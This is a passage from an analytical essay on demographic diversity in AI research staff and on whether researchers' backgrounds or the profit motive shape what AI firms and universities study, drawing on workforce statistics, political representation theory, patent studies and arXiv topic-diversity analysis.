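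West and colleagues had a good reason to ask whether a system should be built at all. Police use face recognition disproportionately on poor people and people of colour, so making it more accurate for Black faces might leave Black people more closely watched. A more diverse team might also cause this if it were told to fix the error rate.

They put much of their hope in employees' protests, such as the walkout by 20,000 Google workers in November 2018, after which Google ended compulsory private arbitration of harassment complaints for full-time staff. (Whittaker had helped organise the walkout, as the report discloses. It also discloses funding from Pivotal Ventures, founded by Melinda Gates, whom the introduction quotes on the mistreatment of women in technology.)

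### Women in AI since 2019

More recent figures come from an August 2026 LinkedIn study, which CIO Dive summarises, and from data on authors and inventors that Stanford HAI obtained from the firm Zeki. WomenTech Network lists LinkedIn's estimates for the whole AI workforce. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* has figures for universities.

| Group | Year of data or report | Women | Source |
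|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure-track AI faculty at 17 universities | 2021 | 16% | AI Index |
| AI professionals on LinkedIn, worldwide | 2024 | 31% | WomenTech Network |
| AI professionals on LinkedIn, US | 2025 | 34% | WomenTech Network |
| Leading AI authors and inventors, US | 2025 | 28% | Stanford HAI |
| New hires for AI roles, US | 2025 | 26% | CIO Dive |
| New hires for AI technical staff roles | 2025 | 18% | CIO Dive |

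The difference between the 28 percent and Element AI's 18 percent does not show that women have gained ground, because Zeki counts inventors and people who release datasets or models, as well as people who write papers. In Zeki's own series, the ratio of men to women has stayed flat since 2010 in almost every country. In 2025, the highest share of women was 32 percent, in Saudi Arabia, and the share was below 20 percent in Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

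LinkedIn's worldwide estimate of women's share has risen from 22 percent in 2018 to 31 percent. Women may have entered AI jobs that Zeki doesn't count, or more people in other occupations may now list AI skills. LinkedIn puts women at 34 percent of American AI professionals but only 26 percent of the latest hires into AI roles. Their share should fall if the two groups are the same, but "AI roles" are probably a narrower and more technical group than "AI professionals".

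Figures from natural language processing are similar. *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) found that women were first authors on 23.2 percent of 15,337 papers at three leading conferences and last authors on 21.7 percent. The last author is usually the senior researcher, so women were a minority among those who lead projects as well as those who carry them out.

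The 2019 report has no figures for OpenAI or Anthropic, which have since become two of the most important firms in the field. The closest figure in LinkedIn's data is women's 18 percent share of hires with the title "member of technical staff". AI laboratories commonly use that title for people who combine research with engineering, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). The figure covers every company that uses the title, so the share at either firm could be higher or lower. According to The Persistent, LinkedIn also found that women's share of staff is about five percentage points lower at AI companies than at other firms, after accounting for country and type of role. Across the 27 countries studied, women held 13 percent of top executive AI posts at AI companies.

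### Race and country of origin

West and colleagues described the places that develop AI as "extremely white". They gave no figure for Asian employees, though American technology companies employ a great many. Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies to companies, compiled EEO-1 forms from five of these companies. The forms were for 2022, except Meta's, which was for 2021. The figures show women of each race as a percentage of all professional staff.

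| Company | Asian women | White women | Latina women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 16.4 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Amazon | 15.1 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Apple | 14.5 | 10.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Meta | 17.7 | 10.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Microsoft | 14.4 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

Asian women outnumber white women at all five companies and make up about half of all women in professional jobs there. The table leaves out men, and it covers all professionals, not only those in AI. But "extremely white" is clearly wrong for the women in these jobs, and it would be surprising if it were true of the men. It would be more accurate to say that the firms employ very few Black and Latino people. Black workers made up 5.7 percent of Google's American staff in its last report (HR Brew, 2025), while about 14 percent of Americans are Black. Google's figure was 2.5 percent in 2018, though part of the increase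 may come from changes in how it counts people of more than one race.

Race is also a poor guide to nationality. An engineer who grew up in Hyderabad and one whose grandparents settled in California may both count as Asian on an American form, but they probably know about different problems. Element AI found that about a third of AI researchers worked outside the country where they earned their PhD. This understates how international the field is, since it doesn't count someone who leaves India for a doctorate at Stanford and then joins Google in California.

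The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI. Most immigrants who arrived earlier are still there, so the make-up of American firms will change slowly. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) reports that Europe and North America are over-represented in language research. In 2017, 55 percent of those counted in the ACL's statistics were from the Americas, and only 23 percent were from Asia and Oceania, where most of the world's people live. The paper found no newer membership data.

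Zeki's data leave out China. Chinese developers made 30 of the 95 notable models of 2025, so these staff figures miss an important part of the industry. West and colleagues limited their description to the West, and people who cite them could usefully keep that qualification.

### Class, education and political views

West and colleagues also called these workplaces "affluent". That is true of salaries, since AI jobs on LinkedIn offered about $177,000 on average in the 2026 study, compared with $80,000 for other jobs. But high salaries don't show what kind of families the employees came from. The report's closest evidence on background is a footnote about a different group, venture investors, 40 percent of whom had attended Stanford or Harvard.

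The data on education are better than the data on gender, and they show a larger imbalance. Dividing a group's share of the workforce by its share of the population gives 1 when the two are equal. Women were 26 percent of new American AI hires and are about half the population, so their ratio is roughly 0.5. Only 9 percent of AI jobs went to people without a bachelor's degree, who are about 60 percent of American adults, so their ratio is about 0.15. Employers have a much better reason to prefer graduates for research than to prefer men. Still, a company could match the population by race and gender and employ almost nobody who has worked in a warehouse.

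The report's figures omit political outlook for a different reason. West and colleagues rejected calls for "cognitive diversity", the idea that differences in how people think should count alongside or instead of race and gender. They pointed out that a dozen white men could count as diverse under that definition. They also saw the idea as a way to ignore the history of discrimination. This is a fair criticism of a company that uses the idea as an excuse not to hire women.

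It is less convincing as a reason to ignore political views when asking whose interests a firm reflects. West and colleagues discuss Kay Coles James, then head of the conservative Heritage Foundation, whom Google appointed to an advisory council on AI in 2019. James is a Black woman, so her appointment made the council more diverse by the measures West and colleagues prefer. Some Google employees objected to her positions on LGBTQ people and immigration, and West and colleagues sided with them. They may have been right about the appointment. But they judged James by what she would argue for, which is a sensible way to judge a representative and requires information that a table of race and gender doesn't contain.

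### The end of company diversity reports

In 2011, Facebook and Amazon were among 20 technology companies that refused to give CNN figures on race and gender, according to Gazetteer SF. Google published its first diversity report in 2014, and Facebook followed about a month later. After that, the companies reported every year.

In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to act against what he called illegal diversity preferences. Google, which sells cloud services to the government, dropped its diversity hiring targets the next month, Fortune (2025) reported. Its parent company, Alphabet, also removed from its annual report a commitment to a workforce "representative of the users we serve". By November, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all stopped publishing diversity data, according to Allwork.Space's *Google, Meta, And Microsoft Quietly End Diversity Reporting As DEI Pullback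 Widens* (2025). Microsoft's last full report, from October 2024, was 44 pages long. The company told reporters that it had moved to "more dynamic" formats, which ESG Dive describes as stories and videos.

Alphabet's old commitment to a workforce that represented its users was more demanding than it may have sounded. Google has users all over the world, so most of such a workforce would be neither white nor American. Google was never close to meeting that standard, and even a staff that matched the US population would have fallen short.

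HR Brew found that three other companies, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, still published figures for 2025. The share of large American companies reporting key workforce figures fell that year, but the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DEI in Transition* (2025) did not consider this a wholesale retreat. Fear of lawsuits could explain much of the change. UnHerd (2025) suggests, without direct evidence, that companies cutting thousands of jobs would also rather not show who is losing them.

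Abi Adamson, who founded a consultancy on workplace culture, told HR Brew that the reports had been "accountability mechanisms" and that companies can't fix problems they don't measure. But West and colleagues described the reports as selective, and the race figures they took from them didn't separate out AI researchers. Losing the reports makes it harder to track the overall workforce at Google or Microsoft, but removes little direct evidence about who does AI research.

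Outsiders can still count names on papers, patents and LinkedIn profiles, though this produces errors and reveals little about race or class. Surveying researchers directly would be better. Those who write company papers are easy to identify, and a random sample of 1,000 replies would measure women's share to within about three percentage points. The survey could also cover where people grew up and whether their parents went to university. The main difficulty would be getting a representative group to answer, especially if their employers had told them not to.

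## Whether researchers' backgrounds change what they study

The shortage of women and of Black and Latino staff in AI firms affects what the public gets from research only if a different staff would do different research. Political theorists have argued for decades about whether legislators' backgrounds change what they do in office, and economists have tested whether backgrounds affect the work of inventors and company founders. The tests on AI researchers are fewer and weaker.

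### Resemblance and representation

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four senses of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises in its entry *Political Representation*. Formalistic representation concerns how representatives get their position and can be punished or removed. Symbolic representation concerns what a representative means to the people represented. Descriptive representation is resemblance, so a farmer in parliament represents other farmers by sharing their way of life. Substantive representation is acting in other people's interests. A lawyer who has never farmed can represent farmers in this sense by voting for what they need. In these terms, critics of AI firms infer a lack of substantive representation from a lack of descriptive representation.

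*Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (Mansbridge, 1999) reports that early research gave little support to the idea that legislators act for the groups they belong to. In the 1970s New Hampshire had more women legislators than any other American state, but most of them did not see themselves as acting for women. The job paid $200 a year and attracted many older homemakers with no wish for a political career. A later study of Black members of Congress found that electing more of them would not necessarily do more for Black people's interests.

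Mansbridge argued that resemblance between legislators and the people they represent matters only in some situations. When a legislature only has to count votes between groups with conflicting interests, accountability can replace resemblance. For example, a right-handed legislator who would lose the next election by ignoring left-handers will vote the way they want. Resemblance helps more when legislators are still working out what is at stake, and most of all when interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that an issue is so new that parties and candidates have taken no position on it. In 1993 Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black US senator, noticed that an amendment would renew a patent on a design containing the Confederate flag. Nobody had campaigned on the issue, and the Senate reversed itself on an amendment that would have passed unnoticed without her.

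Resemblance also helps when a history of domination has left one group distrustful of another, because people speak more freely to someone who shares their experience. (Mansbridge adds two benefits that have little to do with policy. Seeing members of a group in office shows that they are able to rule, and it makes government more legitimate in the group's eyes.)

### Researchers, whom nobody elects

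The public can't vote researchers in or out, so it is doubtful whether they represent anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld counts a person as a representative when the relevant audience accepts them as one. Few users of a chatbot have accepted its engineers in that role. But the staffing route doesn't depend on researchers being representatives. It only requires someone to notice a problem because of the life they have led, as happened in the Senate in 1993.

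Resemblance between researchers and the public is, if anything, more important because researchers aren't elected. Mansbridge could treat resemblance as optional in many cases because voters could also control legislators through elections. People affected by AI research have no such control unless they are customers, regulators or shareholders. Many of their interests are also uncrystallized, since hardly anyone had an opinion about the training data of language models before using one.

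Mansbridge (2023), in *“A Contingent ‘Yes’” Revisited*, extended the argument to academics, saying that they often choose topics because of personal experience and that universities therefore need more descriptive representation if research is to cover issues relevant to everyone. Mansbridge did not think researchers had to belong to a group to do good work on it, and pointed out that several contributors to the same symposium had written about groups they didn't belong to. Mansbridge is a political scientist reflecting on a discipline whose members mostly choose their own topics, so the argument applies better to university AI laboratories than to companies.

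Civil servants are a closer comparison to company researchers than senators are, because both civil servants and company researchers are unelected and have managers. *How Bureaucratic Representation Affects Public Organizational Performance*, which pools the results of many studies, found that public organisations tend to perform better when their staff are more representative. The association was stronger in frontline settings, so it may apply less to AI researchers, who rarely meet the people their systems affect.

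### Women inventors and women's health

The best-known evidence that inventors' backgrounds affect what they invent comes from medicine. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) used National Library of Medicine software to label 441,504 US biomedical patents from 1976 to 2010 as focused on women, men or neither, based on each patent's title, abstract and opening summary. Patents by all-female teams were 35 percent more likely than those by all-male teams to focus on women's health. For teams made up mostly of women, the figure was 18 percent, according to *Fewer women receiving biomedical patents means fewer inventions to treat women* (2021).

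These are relative differences. In conference slides on the same project, Koning (2019) put the share of patents with a female focus at 12.8 percent. A 35 percent increase would raise that to about 17 percent, so most patents by women would still not have a female focus. In The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent*, Koning estimated that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced 6,500 more female-focused inventions over the period, an increase of 12 percent. That would have raised their share of all patents from about 13 percent to a little over 14. Those inventions could matter enormously to women with a neglected disease, but they would have changed the overall direction of biomedical invention only slightly.

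The difference also appears within narrow areas such as atrial flutter, a heart condition, so it doesn't arise only because women and men enter different specialities. But these researchers chose their careers, and some women may go into biomedicine because they want to work on women's health. If so, hiring women from other fields would have a smaller effect.

The position women hold also matters. *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2020) compared research areas over time and found that a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of female inventors brought a 1.2-point rise in the share of female-focused patents. The effect held only where women led the teams, not where more of them worked in supporting roles.

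In the 2019 slides, a patent with a woman in a supporting role was 1.3 percentage points more likely to have a female focus, compared with 2.8 points for a woman in the lead. This seems to conflict with the area-level result, but both could be right. Women may join projects on women's health that others have already started, which would link them to such patents without increasing the number of patents. If so, the area-level result is the better guide to what hiring would achieve.

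### Founders and their customers

Researchers' sex is especially likely to affect what they study in medicine, because some diseases affect only one sex. Einiö, Feng and Jaravel (2023), in *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation*, looked for a similar pattern in ordinary products. They matched 3,380 phone apps from start-ups to records of who used them. Women accounted for 54 percent of the time people spent on these apps. Their share was 9.2 percentage points higher for apps from all-female founding teams than for apps from all-male ones, and the gap was nearly as large among apps of the same type. The gap came mainly from apps used almost entirely by one sex.

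The investors' gender mattered at least as much as the founders'. Apps from companies with only women as venture capitalists had a share of female users 16 percentage points higher than apps from companies with only men. This estimate is too imprecise to show that investors matter more than founders, and women investors may simply pick companies that already serve women. But it suggests that the backgrounds of the people who fund research can influence it, as well as the backgrounds of those who do it.

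For groceries and household goods, the share of sales to households headed by women was 4.7 percentage points higher when a company's founders were all women than when they were all men. For the inventors named on manufacturers' patents, the difference was 2.7 points and only marginally significant. Einiö and colleagues suggest that founders set a company's vision while inventors carry it out. The two figures come from different sets of companies and their margins of error overlap, so the gap between them is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the finding that women in supporting roles don't change what an area invents.

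Social class shows a similar pattern. Innovators from richer families were more likely to work in industries that sell luxuries and less likely in those that sell necessities. The largest estimate, for entrepreneurs in Finland, falls by more than 90 percent when agriculture is left out, presumably because farmers' children take over farms. The smaller estimates for American entrepreneurs and Finnish inventors depend less on agriculture, though the American one is based on only 275 people.

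All these comparisons could reflect money instead of experience, because founders may find it more profitable to sell to people like themselves. To separate the two, Einiö, Feng and Jaravel used differences in who happened to study together at Finnish colleges (*Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality*, 2025). Entrepreneurs who had more fellow students from poorer families were more likely to start a firm selling necessities, but they earned no more from it. Those who had more female fellow students did more business aimed at women. The effects were largest for men and for people from rich families. Background therefore includes the people someone meets later in life, and members of an unrepresentative group can learn from those around them.

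### Biased programmers or biased data

The earlier claim that a diverse team might have caught the flaw in the health-care algorithm is about how well people carry out a task, which an experiment can test more directly. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked each of about 400 machine-learning engineers to write a program that predicted people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of information found on a job application. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 new people whose real scores the experimenters knew. Most of the engineers were taking a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers.

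Cowgill and colleagues assigned the engineers at random to four groups.

| Group | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biased | None |
| 2 | Representative | None |
| 3 | Biased | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| 4 | Biased | The reminder and a plain guide to correcting the data |

The biased data mostly covered people who fitted common expectations about who is good at mathematics. Within each group the experimenters also varied how much the engineers could gain from accurate predictions. To detect discrimination, they had the programs score pairs of imaginary candidates who were identical except for gender.

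Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers who had it working longer and responding more to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. The technical guide reduced bias in the programs of engineers who understood and followed it. Most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

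Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of unconscious gender bias wrote less biased programs. But they found that engineers of the same gender, particularly men, tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's worked better than averaging two men's.

The arithmetic shows what kind of improvement this is. If two engineers' errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

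σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging the two programs' predictions reduces the variance to 0.7σ² if their errors have a correlation of 0.4, and to 0.5σ² if they are uncorrelated. But averaging can't remove an error that both engineers share. If both programs score women 10 points too low, so does the average. Mixed teams made better predictions in this experiment even though no individual member was less biased.

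VentureBeat's *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias* gives nearly the opposite impression. The finding about correlated errors may have prompted the headline, but it concerns pairs of programmers. The study did not show that men's programs were more biased than women's.

The null result is more convincing for women, who were 29 percent of the engineers, than for Black and Latino engineers, who were about 5 percent. Those roughly 20 people were split across four groups, too few to rule out a fairly large difference. The experimenters also chose the problem and the quantity to predict, so the engineers had no chance to make or avoid a mistake like the one in the health-care algorithm, or to show whether they would have preferred to work on something else. The experiment is good evidence against expecting minority engineers to fix biased data by instinct, but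 it hardly tests the claim that background affects which problems researchers choose.

### Topics in AI research

Studies of AI research topics have mostly compared papers instead of running experiments. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, examined British papers on machine learning and society from 2012 and 2015. Those with at least one female co-author were more applied and more "socially aware", and more often used terms such as fairness, mental health and personality. Nesta turned the words of each paper into numbers and compared the resulting "signatures", according to The Conversation's *AI is in danger of becoming too male*.

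Team size could explain some of this difference. If a fifth of researchers are women and teams form at random, 36 percent of two-person teams would include at least one woman, compared with 74 percent of six-person teams. Papers that apply AI to health may need larger teams because they combine several specialities. Those teams would then be more likely to include a woman even if women and men had the same research interests. The comparison also covers two years in one country, well before today's language models.

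Newer studies of neighbouring fields are more detailed. *Gender Differences in Research Topic and Method Selection* (2026) covers three journals in library and information science, a field that includes the study of search algorithms. The share of female authors differed significantly from the field's average in 14 of 17 topics. Women wrote more about health information and school libraries, while men wrote more about retrieval models and algorithms. Men were over-represented in information ethics, contrary to the idea that women take up the ethical questions. *Gender Differences in Research Topic and Method Convergence among Collaborating Scholars* (2026) lists earlier studies that found gender differences in the topics researchers chose in language processing, medicine, economics and political science.

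Men and women in research tend to study different things. The reason is less clear, because supervisors, employers and funders also influence who works on what. If a university steers women towards applied work, hiring more women would not necessarily increase the amount of applied work.

Research on bias in AI is another reason not to expect the topics studied to match the makeup of the researchers. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reviewed 189 papers from leading venues and found that 79.9 percent studied gender bias, 30.2 percent racial or ethnic bias and 13.2 percent bias about nationality. Women are a minority of AI researchers, while many researchers have moved from one country to another. If researchers simply studied the disadvantages they had faced themselves, there would probably be more work on nationality, although women may write a larger share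 of papers on bias than of AI papers in general. Gender may get more attention partly because English pronouns make it easy to test.

The review also found that research on bias overlooks several non-Western communities. *Whose fairness?* warns that definitions and tests of fairness from a few countries, above all the United States, may not work elsewhere. It shows where the research comes from, but not that researchers elsewhere would have chosen different definitions. Research on African languages would be a good place to look for such differences. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) identified about 2,200 papers on these languages since 2005, by more than 4,900 authors. Comparing where those authors grew up with where other language researchers did would test whether an aspect of background other than gender affects what researchers study.

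### From inventors to large firms

The evidence from outside AI is strongest for people who can decide what to make, such as founders and leaders of invention teams. Most researchers in a large firm can't, because although they may propose projects, managers decide which ones get staff and compute.

Suppose a firm runs 100 research projects, 13 of which serve a neglected group, and its researchers choose 10 of the 100 themselves. If replacing the researchers makes each project they choose 35 percent more likely to serve the group, the expected gain is 10 × 0.13 × 0.35, or about half a project. If the same change were made to the people who choose all 100 projects, the expected gain would be about 4.6 projects. The 35 percent comes from comparing all-female with all-male teams, so a realistic change in hiring would have a smaller effect in either case.

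This calculation may underestimate the staff's influence, since managers can only approve ideas that somebody has thought of. Researchers also make many small decisions that no manager reviews, such as which languages to include in a test or which complaints to investigate. For a general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users, those decisions could matter more than which projects managers approve.

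AI problems are also harder to assign to groups than diseases are. A patent on treating endometriosis is plainly meant to help women, but a better reasoning model isn't aimed at any particular group. The results from medicine probably apply best to work on specific failures, such as speech recognition that fails with certain accents, and least well to the large training runs on which a leading firm spends most of its money.

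### A representative firm with the same customers

In a thought experiment, a leading AI firm replaces its staff, including managers, with people who mirror the world's population in gender, nationality and class, but keeps the same investors and source of revenue. The new staff propose three projects, only the first of which the old staff had thought of.

| Project | Users | Yearly payment per user | Revenue | Cost |
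|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | 1 million | $200 | $200 million | $20 million |
| Voice assistant in an overlooked language | 50 million | $1 | $50 million | $20 million |
| Crop-disease adviser for subsistence farmers | 10 million | $0.50 | $5 million | $20 million |

The firm now builds the voice assistant, which it had missed through ignorance. In this case, diverse hiring helps both the firm and the public through the staffing route. The firm doesn't build the crop adviser because the project would lose $15 million a year, even though some of its managers may have grown up on such farms. They might fund it once or twice out of conviction, but investors could replace managers who did so regularly. If compute is scarce, the firm may choose a second product for programmers over even the voice assistant.

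The profit motive could therefore still lead a firm's research away from the public interest even if its staff perfectly represented the public. If a firm with such a staff served everyone equally well, that would be strong evidence that profit had never been the obstacle.

A staff like this would also be hard to recruit, because the work requires long training and many of the world's people never finished school. The Finnish results are more encouraging, since they suggest that even a few colleagues from poorer families could change what the others think of making.

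### An unrepresentative laboratory with a public mandate

A hypothetical laboratory has 50 researchers, all men from rich families and a few elite universities. It sells nothing, and a law requires it to work on a published list of public needs. Independent auditors test the results on every large population group, and the laboratory loses its budget if it fails.

Profit no longer determines what the laboratory builds, and it builds the crop adviser because the list includes it. Its researchers are like the right-handed legislator who votes in left-handers' interests to keep the seat. Where the public's needs are known and someone can check the results, accountability achieves most of what would be gained by having researchers who resemble the public.

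Who is on staff still matters for whatever the list leaves out. If the law requires the laboratory only to identify the patients who most need extra care, the researchers could measure need by past costs, as the health-care algorithm's designers did. They would be following the mandate as they understood it. A colleague who had seen relatives go without treatment might question the measure, and so might an auditor who compared costs with actual illness. The auditor's comparison is more dependable, but somebody has to think of making it.

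Biomedicine has already partly adopted this arrangement. The link between inventors' gender and work on women's health has weakened over time. Einiö and colleagues, citing Koning's study, report that this may be because scientific funding increasingly promoted research on women's health. In consumer products, which had no comparable funding, the link between inventors' and customers' gender stayed about the same from 1984 to 2014, while women's share of inventors rose from 5 to 13 percent. Other differences between the sectors could explain this contrast, but it would be expected if funding for a neglected subject can partly make up for an unrepresentative workforce.

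### Diverse hiring as a remedy

Diverse hiring is thus a reasonable remedy for problems that firms overlook, but not for those they know about and can't profit from. It should work best when it changes who leads projects and approves budgets. The patent evidence suggests that a firm's research will change little if it hires many women as junior engineers but keeps the same people in those roles.

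The number of people from a group also matters within each team. Mansbridge argued that members of a disadvantaged group often need a critical mass before they will voice an unpopular view or others will take it seriously. If a group makes up 5 percent of a firm and the firm forms teams of eight at random, two-thirds of the teams will have nobody from the group. If the group's share rises to 14 percent, 30 percent of teams will still have nobody from it, and only 31 percent will have two or more. The firm could form more teams with at least two members from the group by assigning the same staff deliberately, though this risks confining people to work on their own group's problems when they would rather do something else.

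That risk is a form of what Mansbridge calls essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share one nature and can speak for one another. A Nigerian researcher from a wealthy family in Lagos may know little about subsistence farming. Mansbridge also warns that voters can relax their scrutiny of representatives who resemble them. A company with a diverse staff might similarly get less criticism than its products deserve.

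The case for fair hiring still holds, because people are entitled to equal treatment at work whatever they would choose to study. But firms could find out whether diverse hiring also changes their research, since they know who proposed each project, who approved it and what became of it. If researchers from different backgrounds propose different projects but managers approve the same kinds as before, the obstacle is management or the market. If the proposals hardly differ, diverse hiring probably does little to change AI research, at least among the people these firms now hire.

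## Whether firms study different problems from universities

If the profit motive shapes what firms research, they should study different problems from universities even when their researchers are similar. The large studies of AI research mostly compare papers that have a company author with papers that don't, so they can't fully separate the effect of the profit motive from the effect of whom firms hire. The differences they find are smaller and less consistent than critics of the firms usually imply, and elite universities often resemble the firms.

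### Why a firm might choose different problems

A firm has little reason to fund research that mainly benefits other people. Suppose two projects each cost $40 million. One would be worth $100 million to society, and the firm could collect $60 million of that from customers. The other would be worth $300 million, but the firm could collect only $20 million because anyone could copy the result. The firm will choose the first project, although society would gain $200 million more from the second.

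*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) applies this reasoning to research methods. Keeping a second-best method alive insures everyone against a serious flaw in the leading one, because anyone can switch to it, including the rivals of whoever paid to develop it. The paper cites a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers crowd into the dominant technology for this reason, even when it would be better for society if some of them worked on something else. In a model by Bryan and Lemus, firms race for the results that pay soonest and neglect research that would be worth more in the long run.

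A field can also get stuck with a method through early luck, which economists call lock-in. Suppose method A is initially worth 10 to a researcher and method B is worth 12, and every 1,000 users add 1 to a method's value by writing software for it and training newcomers. If the first 3,000 researchers happen to choose A, it is worth 13 to the next researcher, while B is still worth 12. That researcher chooses A and so does everyone afterwards, though they would all have been better off if the field had settled on B. Nuclear power is a standard example, because early military demand committed the industry to a reactor design less suitable for civilian use.

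Deep learning succeeded partly because suitable hardware happened to be available. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, calls this kind of luck a "hardware lottery". Many of deep learning's main ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, but they became practical only in the 2010s, thanks to GPUs designed for graphics. Its success then attracted money for more chips, data and software that suited the same method.

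University researchers are under similar pressure, since they need publications and use the same chips. Klinger and colleagues expect the pressure on firms to be stronger, because a firm can reuse one method across many products and gains most from work it can use soon. The theory therefore predicts a difference of degree between firms and universities.

### Three measures of variety

To test this, Klinger and colleagues downloaded all 1.84 million articles posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a preprint site that AI researchers use heavily. They began with about 89,000 papers in four AI categories, found the terms that were unusually common there, and searched the other categories for papers that used those terms often. They took authors' affiliations from a Microsoft database and corrected its wrong or missing records for DeepMind and OpenAI.

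They then used a topic model, a program that groups words often found in the same texts. "Clinical", "patients" and "healthcare" formed one topic, for example, and "ads", "click" and "revenue" another. The program estimates how much of each topic is present in each paper's abstract. The researchers removed 193 of the 750 topics it found because they mostly consisted of stock academic phrases or were too short to interpret.

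Thematic diversity depends on how many topics there are, how evenly papers are spread over them and how far apart they are. Topics count as close if they often appear in the same papers. Klinger and colleagues used three measures that weight these aspects differently:

- Balance reflects only how evenly papers are spread. One version is the HHI, with topics in place of firms. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that two randomly chosen papers are on different topics.
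- The Rao-Stirling index also takes account of distance. It is the average distance between two randomly chosen papers, or the sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ over all pairs of different topics, where p is a topic's share and d is the distance between two topics.
- The Weitzman measure ignores shares. It joins the closest topics first, then the next closest, and adds up the distances at which they join.

If image recognition and video recognition are 0.2 apart, and each is 0.9 from theorem proving, the measures give these scores to three invented collections of papers.

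| Collection | 1 − HHI | Rao-Stirling | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half images, half video | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Half images, half theorem proving | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 98% images, 1% video, 1% theorem proving | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

The first two collections score the same on balance, although the second is plainly more varied. The third scores highest on the Weitzman measure, although nearly everyone in it works on the same topic. The Weitzman measure shows which topics still exist, while the other two measures show where most of the work is. Klinger and colleagues calculated three versions of each measure, for example with different definitions of distance, making nine in all.

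### Variety over time

AI research became much more varied after 2012, but the increase stopped in about 2017, as measured by balance and the Rao-Stirling index. The Weitzman measure rose earlier and more smoothly. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with another topic model, with a definition of AI based partly on citations, and with the same number of papers from every year. The results were generally similar, though in some versions variety declined slightly at the end of the period.

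This is evidence that the variety of research stopped growing, not that it shrank. Variety grew during deep learning's first years as the leading method, probably because researchers were trying it on many new problems. The charts also use standardised scores, so they show the direction of each change but not whether it was large.

The balance and Rao-Stirling measures depend on shares, which can mislead in a field that is growing quickly. Sixty percent of the AI papers in the data appeared after 2018. If a topic's share falls by half while the field triples, the number of papers on it still rises by 50 percent. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may underestimate the range of ideas that a growing community explores. Their data also end more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so they don't cover the effect of its success on the field.

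### What company papers are about

Larger collections tend to cover more topics, so Klinger and colleagues drew random samples of 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, all published after 2015. They did this 30 times for each of the nine versions. The company papers were less varied in every version.

The two groups also favoured different topics. The table gives some of the topics that were relatively more common in each.

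| With a company author | Without a company author |
|---|---|
| Online advertising | Law and ethics |
| Product recommendations | Patients and health care |
| Graphics chips and their software | Medical scans |
| Attacks that fool neural networks | Epidemics |
| Source code and software bugs | Self-driving vehicles |
| Reinforcement learning | Swarm optimisation |

(Reinforcement learning trains a program through rewards, and swarm optimisation is an older search method inspired by flocks of birds.)

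If profit shapes what firms study, we would expect them to work on advertising and recommendations. We would also expect them to work on self-driving vehicles, which many companies hoped to sell, so profit doesn't explain the difference there. Firms may have kept that research secret, or universities may have found the subject interesting. The difference in health research could also have a cause other than incentives, since many universities have medical schools and hospitals that give them patients and scans to study.

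The samples were the same size, but the papers without a company author probably come from many more institutions and countries, which would make them more varied even if each university's research were as narrow as each firm's. About 60 percent of the company papers also had an author from a university or other educational institution, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate company researchers from academic ones.

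### Comparing organisations one by one

To deal with the first problem, Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each. They measured the variety of each organisation's work in 2018, 2019 and 2020, adjusting for the year and the number of papers. They used all nine versions of the measure, with and without a separate adjustment for each organisation, which produced 18 estimates of the difference between companies and other organisations.

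Company research was less varied in 15 of the 18 estimates, but only five were significant at the 5 percent level. That count is based on t-values (each estimate divided by its standard error), which have to be about 2 or more in size, because the published table marks every estimate with at least one asterisk, the usual sign of significance, including some with t-values below 0.1. All five significant estimates come from the third version of each measure, so the result depends a good deal on how one defines variety.

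Half of the estimates are also hard to interpret because they include a separate adjustment for each organisation. No organisation in the data changes between being a university and being a company, so this adjustment absorbs any effect of being a company, and the calculation splits the effect between the two arbitrarily. Of the nine estimates without this adjustment, eight suggest that companies' research is narrower, and two are statistically significant. This is modest evidence of a difference between the typical company and the typical university.

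The organisations with the narrowest research included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford. The margins of error are wide, and Klinger and colleagues advise caution. If the finding is right, the profit route doesn't explain it well, because these universities don't sell recommendations or advertising. The staffing route fits better, since elite universities and large firms recruit from the same small group. Elite American universities are also the firms' most frequent research partners, so they may have adopted the firms' interests.

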